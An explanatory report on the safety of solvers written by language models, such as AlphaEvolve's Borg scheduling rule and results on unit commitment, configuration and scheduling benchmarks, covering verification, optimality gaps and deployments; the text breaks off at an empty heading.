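# Safety of Solvers Written by Language Models in Critical Infrastructure

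## What are generated solvers, and what does infrastructure use solvers for?

A solver is a program that searches a very large set of possible plans for one that is valid and, if possible, cheap. Grid operators use solvers to decide which power stations to start, and data centres use them to assign computing jobs to machines. For decades specialists wrote these programs by hand. Language models, AI systems that produce text and code, can now write them too. A generated solver is one in which a language model wrote either all of the code or just the rule at its core.

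Generated solvers are often fast and do well on test problems, but usually nobody has proved that they return a valid answer on every input. On a power grid or a railway, one invalid answer may matter more than good average performance. How much an invalid answer matters depends on which part of the program the model wrote and whether the answer is caught or corrected before anyone acts on it.

### Which power stations to start

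Solvers deal with combinatorial problems, where the goal is to find the best combination, or any valid one, from a finite but very large set. The power industry's standard example is unit commitment, in which an operator uses a demand forecast to decide which power station units to run in each hour, and how much each should produce, to meet demand at the lowest cost. *A Polyhedral Study on Unit Commitment* (Tian, Pan and Li, 2026) lists the usual constraints. A unit that has started must stay on for a minimum time, its output can rise or fall only so fast, transmission lines can carry only so much power, and some capacity must stay in reserve.

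An instance is one case of a problem, with its numbers filled in. For example, a very small instance might have a single hour, three units, and a demand of 100 MW.

| Unit | Output when on | Start cost | Running cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 to 80 MW | 1,000 | 20 |
| B | 20 to 60 MW | 300 | 30 |
| C | 10 to 50 MW | 100 | 50 |

Three units that are each on or off give eight combinations. No unit reaches 100 MW alone, so four of the eight fail at once. The other four are feasible, meaning that they satisfy every constraint:

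| Units on | Cheapest split of the 100 MW | Start costs | Running costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+B | A 80, B 20 | 1,300 | 2,200 | 3,500 |
| A+C | A 80, C 20 | 1,100 | 2,600 | 3,700 |
| A+B+C | A 70, B 20, C 10 | 1,400 | 2,500 | 3,900 |
| B+C | B 60, C 40 | 400 | 3,800 | 4,200 |

In symbols, the one-hour problem is

$$\min \sum_i (s_i u_i + c_i p_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i = D, \quad m_i u_i \le p_i \le M_i u_i, \quad u_i \in \{0,1\}$$

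where $u_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is on, $p_i$ is its output, $s_i$ and $c_i$ are its start and running costs, $m_i$ and $M_i$ are its output limits, and $D$ is the demand. The difficulty comes from the last condition. A station is on or off, never 30% on.

The eight on/off combinations of three units in one hour can be checked by hand, but over 24 hours the same units have 2^72 combinations, or about 5 × 10^21. Real instances cover 36 to 48 hours and hundreds to thousands of generators, on networks with up to tens of thousands of lines, according to *On Mixed Integer Programming Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem* (Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson, 2018). Operators often have up to three hours for the whole process, but they want the plan itself within 10 to 15 minutes, because much of the time is spent checking the input data, testing the plan against the physics of the grid and publishing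 the results. Tian and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a single hour, which means no known method solves every instance in a time that stays manageable as the number of units grows.

There are two broad ways to cope. An exact solver, given enough time, finds an optimal answer and proves it optimal, or proves that no feasible answer exists. To avoid listing every combination, it first removes the condition that each unit must be either on or off, which leaves a much easier problem. The optimal cost of that problem is a lower bound, meaning that no feasible answer can cost less. (The section on checking answers works out a lower bound for these three units.) The solver then splits the problem into cases, such as "A on" and "A off", computes a bound for each, and discards every case whose bound exceeds the best cost found so far. For example, if it has already found the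 plan that costs 3,500, it can discard every plan with A off in one step, because without A only B and C together can reach 100 MW, and they cost 4,200. Once no open case remains, the best plan found is optimal. If time runs out first, the operator still has the best plan found so far and a lower bound to compare its cost with.

A heuristic searches quickly for a good answer but does not prove how good that answer is. One simple heuristic starts the units with the lowest start cost first, until they can cover the demand. It picks C, but 50 MW is too little, so it adds B and stops. The resulting schedule costs 4,200. Tian and colleagues count this method, known as a priority list, among the earliest approaches to unit commitment, and say it usually leads to suboptimal schedules.

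That plan costs 700 more than the optimum of 3,500, an optimality gap of 20%. On a real grid nobody knows the optimum beforehand, so engineers usually measure the gap from a lower bound, which can make it look larger than it is but never smaller. Conventions also differ on what to divide by. *From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (Hu, Zhao and Yue, 2025) divides by the cost of the plan being judged. With 3,500 as the proven bound, its formula would give the same plan a gap of 16.7%.

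American grid operators used to rely on heuristics for unit commitment. Starting with PJM in 2005, they switched to commercial exact solvers, and Knueven and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch saves 5 billion US dollars a year. A generated heuristic would therefore need some advantage over the exact solvers already in daily use, most plausibly speed.

Other infrastructure has problems of the same kind. In data centres, a scheduler assigns jobs to machines in a way meant to limit stranded capacity, such as processors that sit idle because their machine has run out of memory (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). Railway suppliers have to configure control and safety systems, a task that a Siemens benchmark models as five interdependent subproblems; *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code* (Semmelrock, Strizzolo and colleagues, 2026) uses this benchmark. Cloud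 companies must route traffic over links of limited capacity. Microsoft's heuristic, the test case in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025), sends small demands along their shortest paths and optimises only the rest.

### Three ways a language model can produce a solver

The model can write only the problem statement, which consists of the variables, constraints and cost, and leave the search to an existing exact solver. Hu and colleagues built such a system for unit commitment using GPT-4, now an old model. A user describes the units and the demand in plain English. The model puts the numbers into a fixed format, and a validator checks them, for instance by confirming that no unit's minimum output exceeds its maximum. The model then writes the code that passes the problem to Gurobi, a commercial exact solver. If Gurobi returns an error or finds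 no feasible plan, the model receives the message and attempts a repair, up to five times. Hu and colleagues report success on all their test scenarios, which had fleets of 3 to 100 units.

Gurobi can still prove a solution optimal in this arrangement, but only for the problem as the language model wrote it. Suppose the model omitted unit A's 80 MW limit. An exact solver would then produce a plan that runs A alone at 100 MW, at a cost of 3,000, and prove it optimal, even though the real station could not carry it out.

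Alternatively, the model writes the whole search program. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the approaches on 100 combinatorial problems. In one condition, the models had to write a complete algorithm in Python using only the standard library, including all the pruning and backtracking. In two others, they only stated the problem for OR-Tools, Google's open-source solver, either through Python or in the modelling language MiniZinc. Writing the whole program gives the model the most freedom, which can help where exact solvers are too slow. Semmelrock and colleagues report programs that beat leading solvers by orders of magnitude on large or hard instances. It also leaves the most room for error, because the model can make a mistake in a constraint, in the search, or in a shortcut that skips the only feasible answers.

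In the most confined arrangement, the model writes a single scoring rule, and a program that people wrote and trust does everything else. In the start-cost heuristic, for example, the rule scores the units by start cost, and the surrounding program starts them in order of score until they can cover the demand, then sets their outputs. If the rule used running cost instead, the same program would start A, then B, and reach the optimum.

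Novikov and colleagues describe a generated rule that Google uses in this arrangement in its data centres. Google's scheduler, Borg, first finds the available machines that can run a job. The rule only ranks those machines, broadly favouring those where the job would take similar shares of the free processor capacity and the free memory. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction", which is fair provided Borg enforces every constraint that matters. A poor rule can then waste capacity, but it cannot put a job on a machine that is unable to run it.

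### The code evolution loop

A model can write any of these in one attempt. Many of the best-known generated heuristics, however, came out of code evolution, a loop in which a language model rewrites programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the best stay in the pool for further rewriting. FunSearch set the pattern. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it on open problems in mathematics and on bin packing, where items of various sizes arrive one at a time and have to go into as few bins as possible. For bin packing the loop ran like this:

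1. The researchers supplied an evaluator, a fixed program that puts each item into the bin with the highest score, and a first version of the scoring function. That first version was "best fit", which chooses the bin where the item leaves the least room.
2. The system drew two earlier functions from its database, favouring high-scoring and short ones. It placed them in a prompt, the weaker one first, followed by the header of a third function with an empty body.
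3. The language model wrote the missing body.
4. The evaluator ran the new function on a set of training instances and combined the results into one score. It threw out functions that exceeded the time or memory limit or produced invalid output.
5. The survivors went into the database, and the loop began again.

The database was divided into "islands" that evolved independently. Every four hours, the system wiped the weaker half of the islands and restarted each with a good program from a surviving island, to keep the search from settling too early on one idea. A run took on the order of a million samples from the model. On the smallest of four standard benchmark sets, the resulting rule used 5.30% more bins than a lower bound, compared with 5.81% for best fit.

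AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, uses the same loop as FunSearch but can change more code. It evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch evolved one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needs thousands of samples rather than millions. It changes only the blocks of code that an engineer has marked. The model usually proposes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement. Evaluation can run in stages, with small tests first, so that rejecting faulty programs takes little compute. Novikov and colleagues also tried the system without evolution, giving the model the same starting program each time, and got clearly worse results on both tasks they tested.

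The loop can produce complete search programs as well as rules. In the "search mode" that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes, each candidate is itself a search heuristic. The evaluator runs it for a fixed time and scores it by the best answer it finds. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to cloud customers. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, they supply starting code that already works and their own measures of performance. The overview describes the tool as "possibly applicable" to integer programming, a family of problems that includes unit commitment, and lists FunSearch as legacy.

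Anyone can run a similar loop with OpenEvolve, an open-source version that appeared within a week of AlphaEvolve. *OpenEvolve* (2025), an article by its developer, describes a run in which the task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The first program placed the circles in rings and scored about 1.87. By generation 10 a hexagonal layout had reached 2.18, and by generation 100 a grid had reached 2.32. The final program used a standard numerical optimiser instead of a fixed layout and scored 2.634, almost exactly AlphaEvolve's result. The developer never specified which layout to use, but did change the instructions midway to suggest optimisation techniques.

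The results of such a loop depend on the evaluator, including how it treats invalid answers. *Automated Heuristic Design for Unit Commitment Using Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied FunSearch to a simulated system of 10 generating units over 24 hours. Each missing unit of power added a penalty of 10,000 to the score. The best schedule cost 4,884 dollars, compared with 5,236 for a genetic algorithm, an older method that combines and mutates candidate schedules. The paper did not include a comparison with an exact solver, so the optimality gap is unknown. The penalty was large enough to deter shortfalls, because even one whole missing unit of power would add more to the score than the entire schedule cost. In the three-unit example, any penalty below 45 per missing megawatt would be too small, because running A alone and leaving 20 MW of demand unmet would be cheaper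 than also starting B.

Semmelrock and colleagues took more care on this point. Their tool, CheckMate, plugs into OpenEvolve and needs a specification, a precise statement of what counts as a correct answer. An existing solver then serves as the checker, a program that tests whether an answer meets the specification. CheckMate ran every candidate program on up to 25 training instances and reported failures to the language model. In the hardest case, it also named the violated constraints.

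### What "without formal verification" means

Even a CheckMate verdict covers only one answer to one instance, so it doesn't establish what the program will do on other instances. Formal verification would, because it is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. A solver "without formal verification" has been tested on examples, perhaps many, but not proved correct for all inputs. Exactness is a property of the method rather than the program, so a solver that implements an exact method can still contain bugs.

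Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up FlashAttention, a core routine in language models. During evolution, the system compared each new version with the original on random inputs. This was enough to guide the search, but human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Expert review provides much more assurance than testing, though it is still not a machine-checked proof.

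The three units show why the difference matters. Suppose a program uses the running-cost rule and checks only whether the units it has started can produce enough. At 100 MW it finds the optimum. At 60 MW it starts A alone, for 2,200, although B alone would cost 2,100. At 30 MW it starts A again, but the plan is infeasible because A cannot run below 40 MW. B could have met that demand for 1,200. Ten thousand tests with demand between 40 and 190 MW would all return feasible plans and would not reveal this fault. A proof would have to cover every demand the units can meet, from 10 to 190 MW, and would fail for the demands below 40 MW.

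## Where are generated solvers already running?

Generated solvers run in production at Google and in at least one warehouse, where a bad answer mostly wastes computing capacity or adds travel distance. Several other companies have tried generated code on their own data without saying that it controls live operations. The published results for power grids come from simulations.

### Google's data centres

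The best-documented case is a rule generated by AlphaEvolve that ranks machines for Borg, Google's scheduler. The rule had been in production for over a year when Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It recovered on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise have sat idle.

The rule is short enough to write out. If a job would take a fraction $a$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction $b$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

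$$-\left(a + b + \frac{a}{b} + \frac{b}{a}\right)$$

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score, among other objectives. For a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory, three machines might compare like this:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| Y | 20 | 10 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 |
| Z | 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

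Y scores worst because the job would leave it with 18 free cores but only 2 GB of free memory. Of the two balanced machines, Z, the emptier one, scores better. Best fit, the rule FunSearch started from on bin packing, would tend to rank the fuller one higher.

AlphaEvolve started from the rule Borg already used. A simulator of Google's data centres evaluated each candidate on historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. Engineers then tested the new rule on recent workloads that had not been used in the evolution. It beat the old rule, so they installed it across the whole fleet, and measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator's results.

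These tests support the claim that the rule saves capacity. The rule's safety depends on Borg, which lets it rank only machines that can run the job. Bad rankings would strand capacity, which Google would probably see in its fleet measurements.

The rule could also fail to return a number. The published formula divides by both $a$ and $b$, so it is undefined for a job that requests no memory. The formula doesn't guard against this itself, so presumably either Borg never passes it such a job or the production version handles the case.

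Google could instead have used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Novikov and colleagues report that the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, which they call "essential qualities for a mission-critical system". Reading the code comes close to a full check for a formula with four terms, but that advantage shrinks as the generated program grows to hundreds of lines.

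A second generated heuristic helps train Google's Gemini models. It decides how to cut large matrix multiplications into tiles. Engineers wrote the multiplication code and the heuristic doesn't change it, so a poor choice of tiles makes the calculation slower but not wrong. Engineers collected matrix sizes from real use, evolved the heuristic on half of them and tested it on the other half. It made the multiplications 23% faster on average than the experts' heuristic did, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

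Less has been published about Spanner, Google's distributed database. Spanner stores new data in sorted files and later merges them, a process called compaction, which is guided by heuristics. In an update of May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had refined these heuristics and reduced write amplification by 20%. Write amplification is the amount of data the database writes to storage divided by the amount it was asked to write. They described no tests. If the heuristics only choose which files to merge and when, and older code does the merging, a bad choice would waste writes but leave the data intact. However, they did not explain how Google divided the work.

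Google applied stricter checks when AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip. The circuit is a useful comparison even though it is not a solver, because its output is used without passing through a trusted program. A mistake could silently corrupt calculations and would be hard to fix once the chips were made. The change therefore had to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still worked correctly, and TPU designers also validated it. Other design tools later found the same simplification independently.

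Novikov and colleagues call the new circuit "functionally equivalent" to the old one, so the engineers could use the old circuit as a complete specification. Solver developers often lack such a reference. A new scheduling heuristic, for example, has none because it is meant to make different choices from the old one.

### A warehouse in Poland, and other customers

The clearest case outside Google is a Polish warehouse run by the logistics company FM Logistic. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes a site with more than 17,700 picking locations, where up to several dozen operators on electric trucks collect cartons. Software assigns the orders that each operator collects on one tour. The company gave AlphaEvolve its existing program, which built tours one step at a time.

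The evolved program starts each tour from a dense cluster of items. It discards unsuitable orders with a quick filter and simulates the travel distance only for the best remaining candidates. If it cannot fill a truck efficiently, it puts the orders back in the pool for a later tour. Routing efficiency improved by 10.4%, which saves over 15,000 km of travel a year at full scale, and the pilot now runs in production.

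AlphaEvolve changed much more here than a four-term formula, so more depended on the evaluator, which scored candidates on 60 tours, a little over an hour of workforce data. The evaluator penalised programs for overloading a truck, missing a pending order, assigning the same box twice, letting newer orders overtake older ones, or running too slowly for live use. According to trans.info's *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve ‘global first’*, FM Logistic validated each suggested change in a simulation of the warehouse and noted that the "best" result is not always suitable for a live site.

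An hour of data is a small sample and is unlikely to include the busiest day of the year. The penalties also apply only during evolution. Once the program is live, a box assigned twice has to be caught some other way, and neither account describes a checker for live tours. Warehouse staff can do some of this checking. An operator who arrives at an empty shelf will notice, and Klimowicz and Nawalgaria describe the new rules as readable enough for warehouse teams to review and adjust.

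Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. The announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), presents results from 16 organisations. Some of these results are clearly from trials. Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, cut running time by over 90% in early tests on benchmark data. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve to write low-level routines for its Frontier supercomputer and calls the work a first step. None of the 16 operates a power grid, railway, airline, water supply or hospital.

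Customers run the evaluator on their own machines. Google recommends four steps: define the problem, establish a scoring function, optimise, and deploy the result "directly into your production workloads". These steps don't require an independent check between optimising and deploying, so a constraint missing from the scoring function could still be missing in production. Customers can add one. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, reports that its engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

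Research covers a wider range of problems than these deployments. The case studies in *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) include using cheap, interruptible cloud machines for jobs with deadlines, and scheduling database transactions. Researchers have also tested generated solvers on problems from Siemens and the steelmaker voestalpine, which the next section discusses.

### Power grids

The most prominent grid result concerns AC optimal power flow. Unit commitment is the problem of choosing which power stations run. AC optimal power flow is the problem of then setting their outputs and the voltages across the network at the lowest cost that the physics of alternating current allows. The equations are nonlinear and slow to solve on a large grid, so researchers train neural networks to predict the answer directly. However, a predicted answer may violate the equations.

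Google had trained such a network, and only 14% of its answers were feasible. Novikov and colleagues reported in the May 2026 update that AlphaEvolve helped raise the share to over 88%, but they do not say which part of the code it changed. A neural network still produces the answer, so this is a looser example of a generated solver than the Borg rule, and an engineer cannot check the network by reading it.

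The improvement is large, but up to 12% of the answers are still infeasible. If a control room ran the network every five minutes, it could get as many as 34 infeasible answers a day. Something would have to catch each one and repair or replace it. The update says only that the improvement reduces the need for "other costly post-processing steps". It does not give the size of the test grids, the optimality gap of the feasible answers, or the tolerance within which an answer counted as feasible.

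That tolerance strongly affects which answers pass. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) tested a similar neural network on small standard grids. Its predicted costs came within 1% of the optimum on every grid, but the predictions were often infeasible. The largest violations were in power balance, the requirement that the power entering each point of the grid equals the power leaving it. They ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01 "per unit", a relative scale on which 1 often stands for 100 MW. On that scale the mismatches would be about 0.01 to 1 MW, so a tolerance of 2 MW would pass all of these answers and a tolerance of 0.001 MW would pass none.

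Errors can be far larger on inputs chosen to cause them. In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) searched for such inputs to a network that predicts power flows on a 14-point test grid, and found cases where the predicted voltage was off by 0.08 per unit, or 8% of its nominal value. Parker tested a different network from the one AlphaEvolve improved, so his result gives no error rate for Google's, but it suggests that a high average success rate is poor evidence about the worst case. Researchers were still working on the problem in October 2026, when *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (2026) examined a common reason why such networks return infeasible answers when conditions differ from those in training.

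Kohli and Vahdat write in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* that AlphaEvolve showed its potential to stabilise power grids "in simulations". Google names no grid operator that uses the result.

The FunSearch study of unit commitment by Lv and colleagues is further from practice. The generated schedule beat a genetic algorithm's on a 10-unit system, with data from a 2010 conference paper. But the grid model left out start-up costs, reserve requirements, limits on how fast a unit can change its output, and transmission lines. Lv and colleagues also kept the best of many runs (the paper gives the number as both 50 and 20) and tested the program only on the day of demand they had used to evolve it, so the study doesn't show how it would perform on other days.

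It is also unclear what an operator would gain from a generated solver. Hu and colleagues found that the exact solver Gurobi took about 1.8 seconds on average on synthetic instances with 50 to 100 units, so it should solve ten-unit instances quickly. A convincing case for a generated solver would need instances on which exact solvers are too slow, and this study has none.

Utilities do use AI in other ways. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, lists demand forecasting and deciding which equipment to maintain first, and reports that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done or why. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports savings at two American utilities, including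 20 million dollars from optimising dispatch, the choice of how much each station produces. Such savings are not evidence of a generated solver, because a utility could get them by feeding better forecasts into an optimiser that people wrote.

A search of AlphaEvolve's published deployments and 2026 grid news found no generated solver in a safety function, meaning a function whose failure could directly injure people or cut off customers' power. The search did not cover railways, aviation, water or hospitals, so generated solvers may be in use there. Operators may also use generated code without announcing it.

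### Outages and AI-written code

A single search of recent news also found no outage traced to a generated solver, but it did not check earlier incidents one by one. AI-written code in general does appear to cause outages. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had such an outage. That figure counts organisations rather than programs, so it cannot be turned into a failure rate for solvers.

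The explanations so far for a series of large US outages in mid-November 2026 involve AI less directly than many people suspected. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that banks and the National Security Agency linked their outages to hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had found. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, likewise attributes some of the outages to such repairs. Both describe AI finding flaws, not writing the code that failed. Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*, report that the grounding of all US flights on November 13 was finally blamed on newly installed fibre-optic cable.

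*AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, by the software developer Woodruff (2026), describes a Microsoft outage caused by a faulty fix. Microsoft had installed the fix in July on the servers that handle incoming traffic for Microsoft 365. The fault stayed in service worldwide for over three months before the outage because the servers locked up only under a certain type of load. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, but a generated solver could carry a dormant fault of the same kind, and outage reports would miss it until it caused an outage. They would also miss a solver that keeps choosing feasible but needlessly expensive plans, because it raises the operator's costs without stopping anything from working.

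## How far from optimal are generated solvers, and what does the gap cost?

Generated solvers do best on large instances, where they have found good answers after exact solvers ran out of time or memory. On problems that exact solvers handle well, generated solvers have usually given worse answers, often by several percent. They normally don't prove how far their answers are from the optimum in either case. That can matter even when the gap is tiny, because a 0.1% gap in an electricity market can decide which power stations earn money.

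### Three industrial problems

Semmelrock and colleagues, at the universities of Klagenfurt and Udine, compared generated programs with exact solvers on three industrial problems. House configuration is a simplified Siemens task in which electronic modules are represented as "things" that belong to persons. The solver must put the things into cabinets and the cabinets into rooms, following rules on capacity, ownership and order. Combined configuration is the railway-inspired benchmark with five interdependent subproblems. The third problem, from the steelmaker voestalpine, is to schedule metal-cutting operations. Each operation needs a machine, its settings and a worker to set it up. The schedule should minimise lateness first, then energy use, then total duration.

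The two configuration problems ask only for a valid answer, so scheduling is the only one with a cost to minimise.

For each problem, the researchers ran code evolution four times on a training set and tested the best program from each run on other instances. House configuration had 15 training instances and 36 test instances, combined configuration had 25 and 79, and scheduling had 15 and 36. For house configuration and scheduling, two thirds of the test instances were hard, and some were much larger than any training instance. The largest house instances had about 30,000 things, six times the training maximum. The evolved programs and the exact solvers all had 600 seconds and 32 GB of memory per instance. The exact solvers were clingo, an open-source solver that works from logical rules, for the configuration problems, and IBM's CP Optimizer for scheduling.

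The table gives the percentage of test instances solved. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the generated program with the lowest overall percentage and the second is for the one with the highest.

| Test instances | House: generated | House: exact | Combined: generated | Combined: exact | Scheduling: generated | Scheduling: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 100 | 63 / 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
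| Moderate | 100 | 67 | 88 / 85 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Hard | 100 | 0 | 96 / 88 | 4 | 100 | 42 |
| All | 100 | 28 | 82 / 89 | 65 | 100 | 61 |

On house configuration, clingo failed on 26 instances, running out of time on 13, running out of memory on 8 and hitting internal errors on 5. The best generated program took 0.08 seconds on average. It works out how many cabinets and rooms the things need, sorts everything by owner and fills the cabinets in order, with essentially no search. A competent programmer could presumably have written the same program, but the study includes no comparison with a hand-written heuristic. The result is good evidence that a program made for one problem can beat a general-purpose exact solver, but it is little help in judging whether language models can beat specialists.

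On scheduling, CP Optimizer found no schedule for 14 of the 24 hard instances, while the best generated program always found one and took 1.26 seconds on average. On instances with 200 jobs or more, the program's schedules were on average 49% better on lateness than CP Optimizer's. Where CP Optimizer did better, it was only slightly better and used the full ten minutes. It proved an optimum for only the smallest instance, so nobody knows how far from optimal either method was on the other 35.

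### Easy instances that the generated programs missed

The most instructive result came from combined configuration, where the exact solver and the generated programs failed on different instances. The exact solver solved all 27 easy instances, while the strongest generated program missed two and the weakest missed ten. On the 26 hard instances, the exact solver solved only one, while the same two generated programs solved 23 and 25.

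A possible reason is that the best program can discard the only branch that leads to a valid answer. It builds an answer step by step, drops branches that look hopeless and backtracks only to a limited extent. An exact solver eventually tries every branch it cannot rule out, which works as long as the instance is small enough.

The overall figures of 89% and 65% don't show this. An operator's current solver can handle most of its everyday instances, or the operator would have replaced it already. For that operator, two new failures on easy instances could outweigh 22 new successes on hard ones.

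Using several programs together removes much of the problem. Between them, the four generated programs solved every training and test instance of combined configuration, which Semmelrock and colleagues believe nobody had done before. The best program needed 0.12 seconds per instance. Running all four and keeping any answer that passes the check would take about a second if the others are similarly fast. An operator could also keep the exact solver as a fallback for the easy instances.

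The study did not test impossible instances. The researchers assumed that every training instance had a solution, and every test instance had one. In the combined configuration, a program could stop and report that an instance appeared to have no solution, but the feedback to the language model then treated this as the program's error. Code evolution therefore did not reward programs for recognising impossible instances. Exact solvers can prove that an instance is impossible, but when a heuristic finds no plan, one may still exist. A grid operator needs such a proof when two stations have failed and the operator must determine whether the remaining ones can meet demand.

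Checking an answer took 3.0 seconds per instance on average for house configuration, 0.1 for combined configuration and 1.9 for scheduling, and about 18 seconds in the worst case. For house configuration, checking an answer took nearly 40 times as long as finding it, but the total was still far below the ten-minute limit. Each training run took 1 to 16 hours and cost at most 20 euros in model fees, and the whole study cost less than 200 euros. The study used GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which are now old, so newer models might well do better.

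### Gaps measured against exact methods

Çetinkaya, Büyüktahtakın and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Heuristics with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Mixed-Integer Programs*, measured gaps against proven optima. The problem is to schedule jobs on a single machine to minimise total lateness, given each job's processing time and due date. They ran a FunSearch-style loop twice, starting from a different classic rule each time. The due-date rule picks the job that is due first. The modified rule compares jobs by their due date or the earliest time they could now finish, whichever is later. The table shows the average gap above the optimum.

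| Jobs | Due-date rule | Rule generated from it | Modified rule | Rule generated from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46.6% | 12.8% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 59.6% | 28.1% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 63.0% | 52.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 127.5% | 271.8% | 48.8% | 48.4% |

The starting rule mattered more than the evolution did. Evolution improved the modified rule only slightly, and the other generated rule never came close to it. The loop had trained on instances with 25 jobs, and at 500 jobs the weaker generated rule was worse than the rule it came from. (A later section covers performance on unfamiliar inputs.)

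The jump to 48% probably occurs because, when the optimum is close to zero, even a small absolute gap is a large percentage. In one group of 500-job instances, the optimal total lateness averaged only 38 time units, so the better generated rule's 99% gap amounted to roughly 38 extra units. In another group, the gap was just 3.3%, but the optimum averaged 2.35 million units, so the rule added about 77,000 units, which would matter far more to a planner.

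Whether a generated heuristic is worth using also depends on which exact method it is compared with. Gurobi could not solve some 20-job instances within an hour, but a specialised exact method solved the 500-job instances in 1.1 seconds on average. The generated rule took less than a thousandth of a second, but few schedulers would accept a worse plan to save about a second.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierCO*, covered more ground. They tested three systems in which a language model writes and refines solvers, on eight combinatorial problems with an hour per instance. They measured gaps from the best known answer and counted an infeasible answer as a gap of 100%. Over all eight problems, the three systems averaged between 13% and 20%. On four of the problems the best conventional solver was an exact one, and the hard instances came out as follows:

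| Problem | Exact solver | Its average gap | Gaps of the three generated solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which depots to open, and whom each serves | Gurobi | 0.01% | 7.4% to 24.9% |
| Fewest points that cover a network | Gurobi | 0.63% | 5.7% to 95.2% |
| Job shop with a choice of machines | CPLEX | 0.01% | 1.1% to 12.1% |
| Cheapest tree that connects given points | SCIP-Jack | 0.50% | 5.8% to 10.0% |

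The comparison slightly favors Gurobi, because the best known answers for its two problems came from longer Gurobi runs. Even so, a gap of 7% or more on the depot problem is large. Generated solvers beat the best conventional solver on only two of the sixteen test sets, by about 0.2 percentage points each time, and in both cases the conventional solver was a heuristic.

All three systems used o4-mini, a much weaker model than today's. Newer models have reversed the result on some problems. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote a solver for very large job shops, in which each job has to visit a series of machines in a fixed order. The main instance had 100 jobs, 1,000 machines and 100,000 operations. The best published schedule was 2.1% above the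 lower bound, and the agent's solver cut this to 0.6%. Without changes, the solver improved the best known schedules for all ten instances of that family and reached a proven optimum on two. With equal computing budgets, its schedules were 0.0% to 1.8% above the lower bound, compared with 2.6% to 5.8% for CP Optimizer and 2.4% to 4.4% for Hexaly, both commercial solvers.

These are strong results, and independent checkers verified every schedule. But Albrecht and colleagues chose their problems partly because commercial solvers' results were often far from the lower bound, which gave the agent more room than usual to improve on them. On one set of instances with transport robots, where machine time mattered more than travel time, CP Optimizer still did better. Lower bounds are also useful for checking published results. Albrecht and colleagues derived new ones for the transport problem and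 found that eleven published results were better than any schedule for the distributed data could be.

*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on developing solvers from scratch. The agents beat the human-designed algorithms on flow shops, where every machine processes the jobs in the same order, but stayed far behind expert solvers on the travelling salesman problem and two industrial competition problems. When the agents instead started from one of the best existing travelling salesman programs, they improved it no more than a simple change of parameters would have.

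A generated program can also call an exact solver. In *HeurEvo*, Wu, Barbalho and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that build a rough answer and then pass selected parts of the problem to Gurobi. On unseen instances of 11 synthetic problems, the programs' two-minute answers were on average 1.45% better than the best answers Gurobi alone had found in 48 hours. Calling an exact solver in this way may be more promising for infrastructure than replacing it. However, even if Gurobi proves its answer to one part optimal, the whole plan may not be.

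### Exact solvers stop early too

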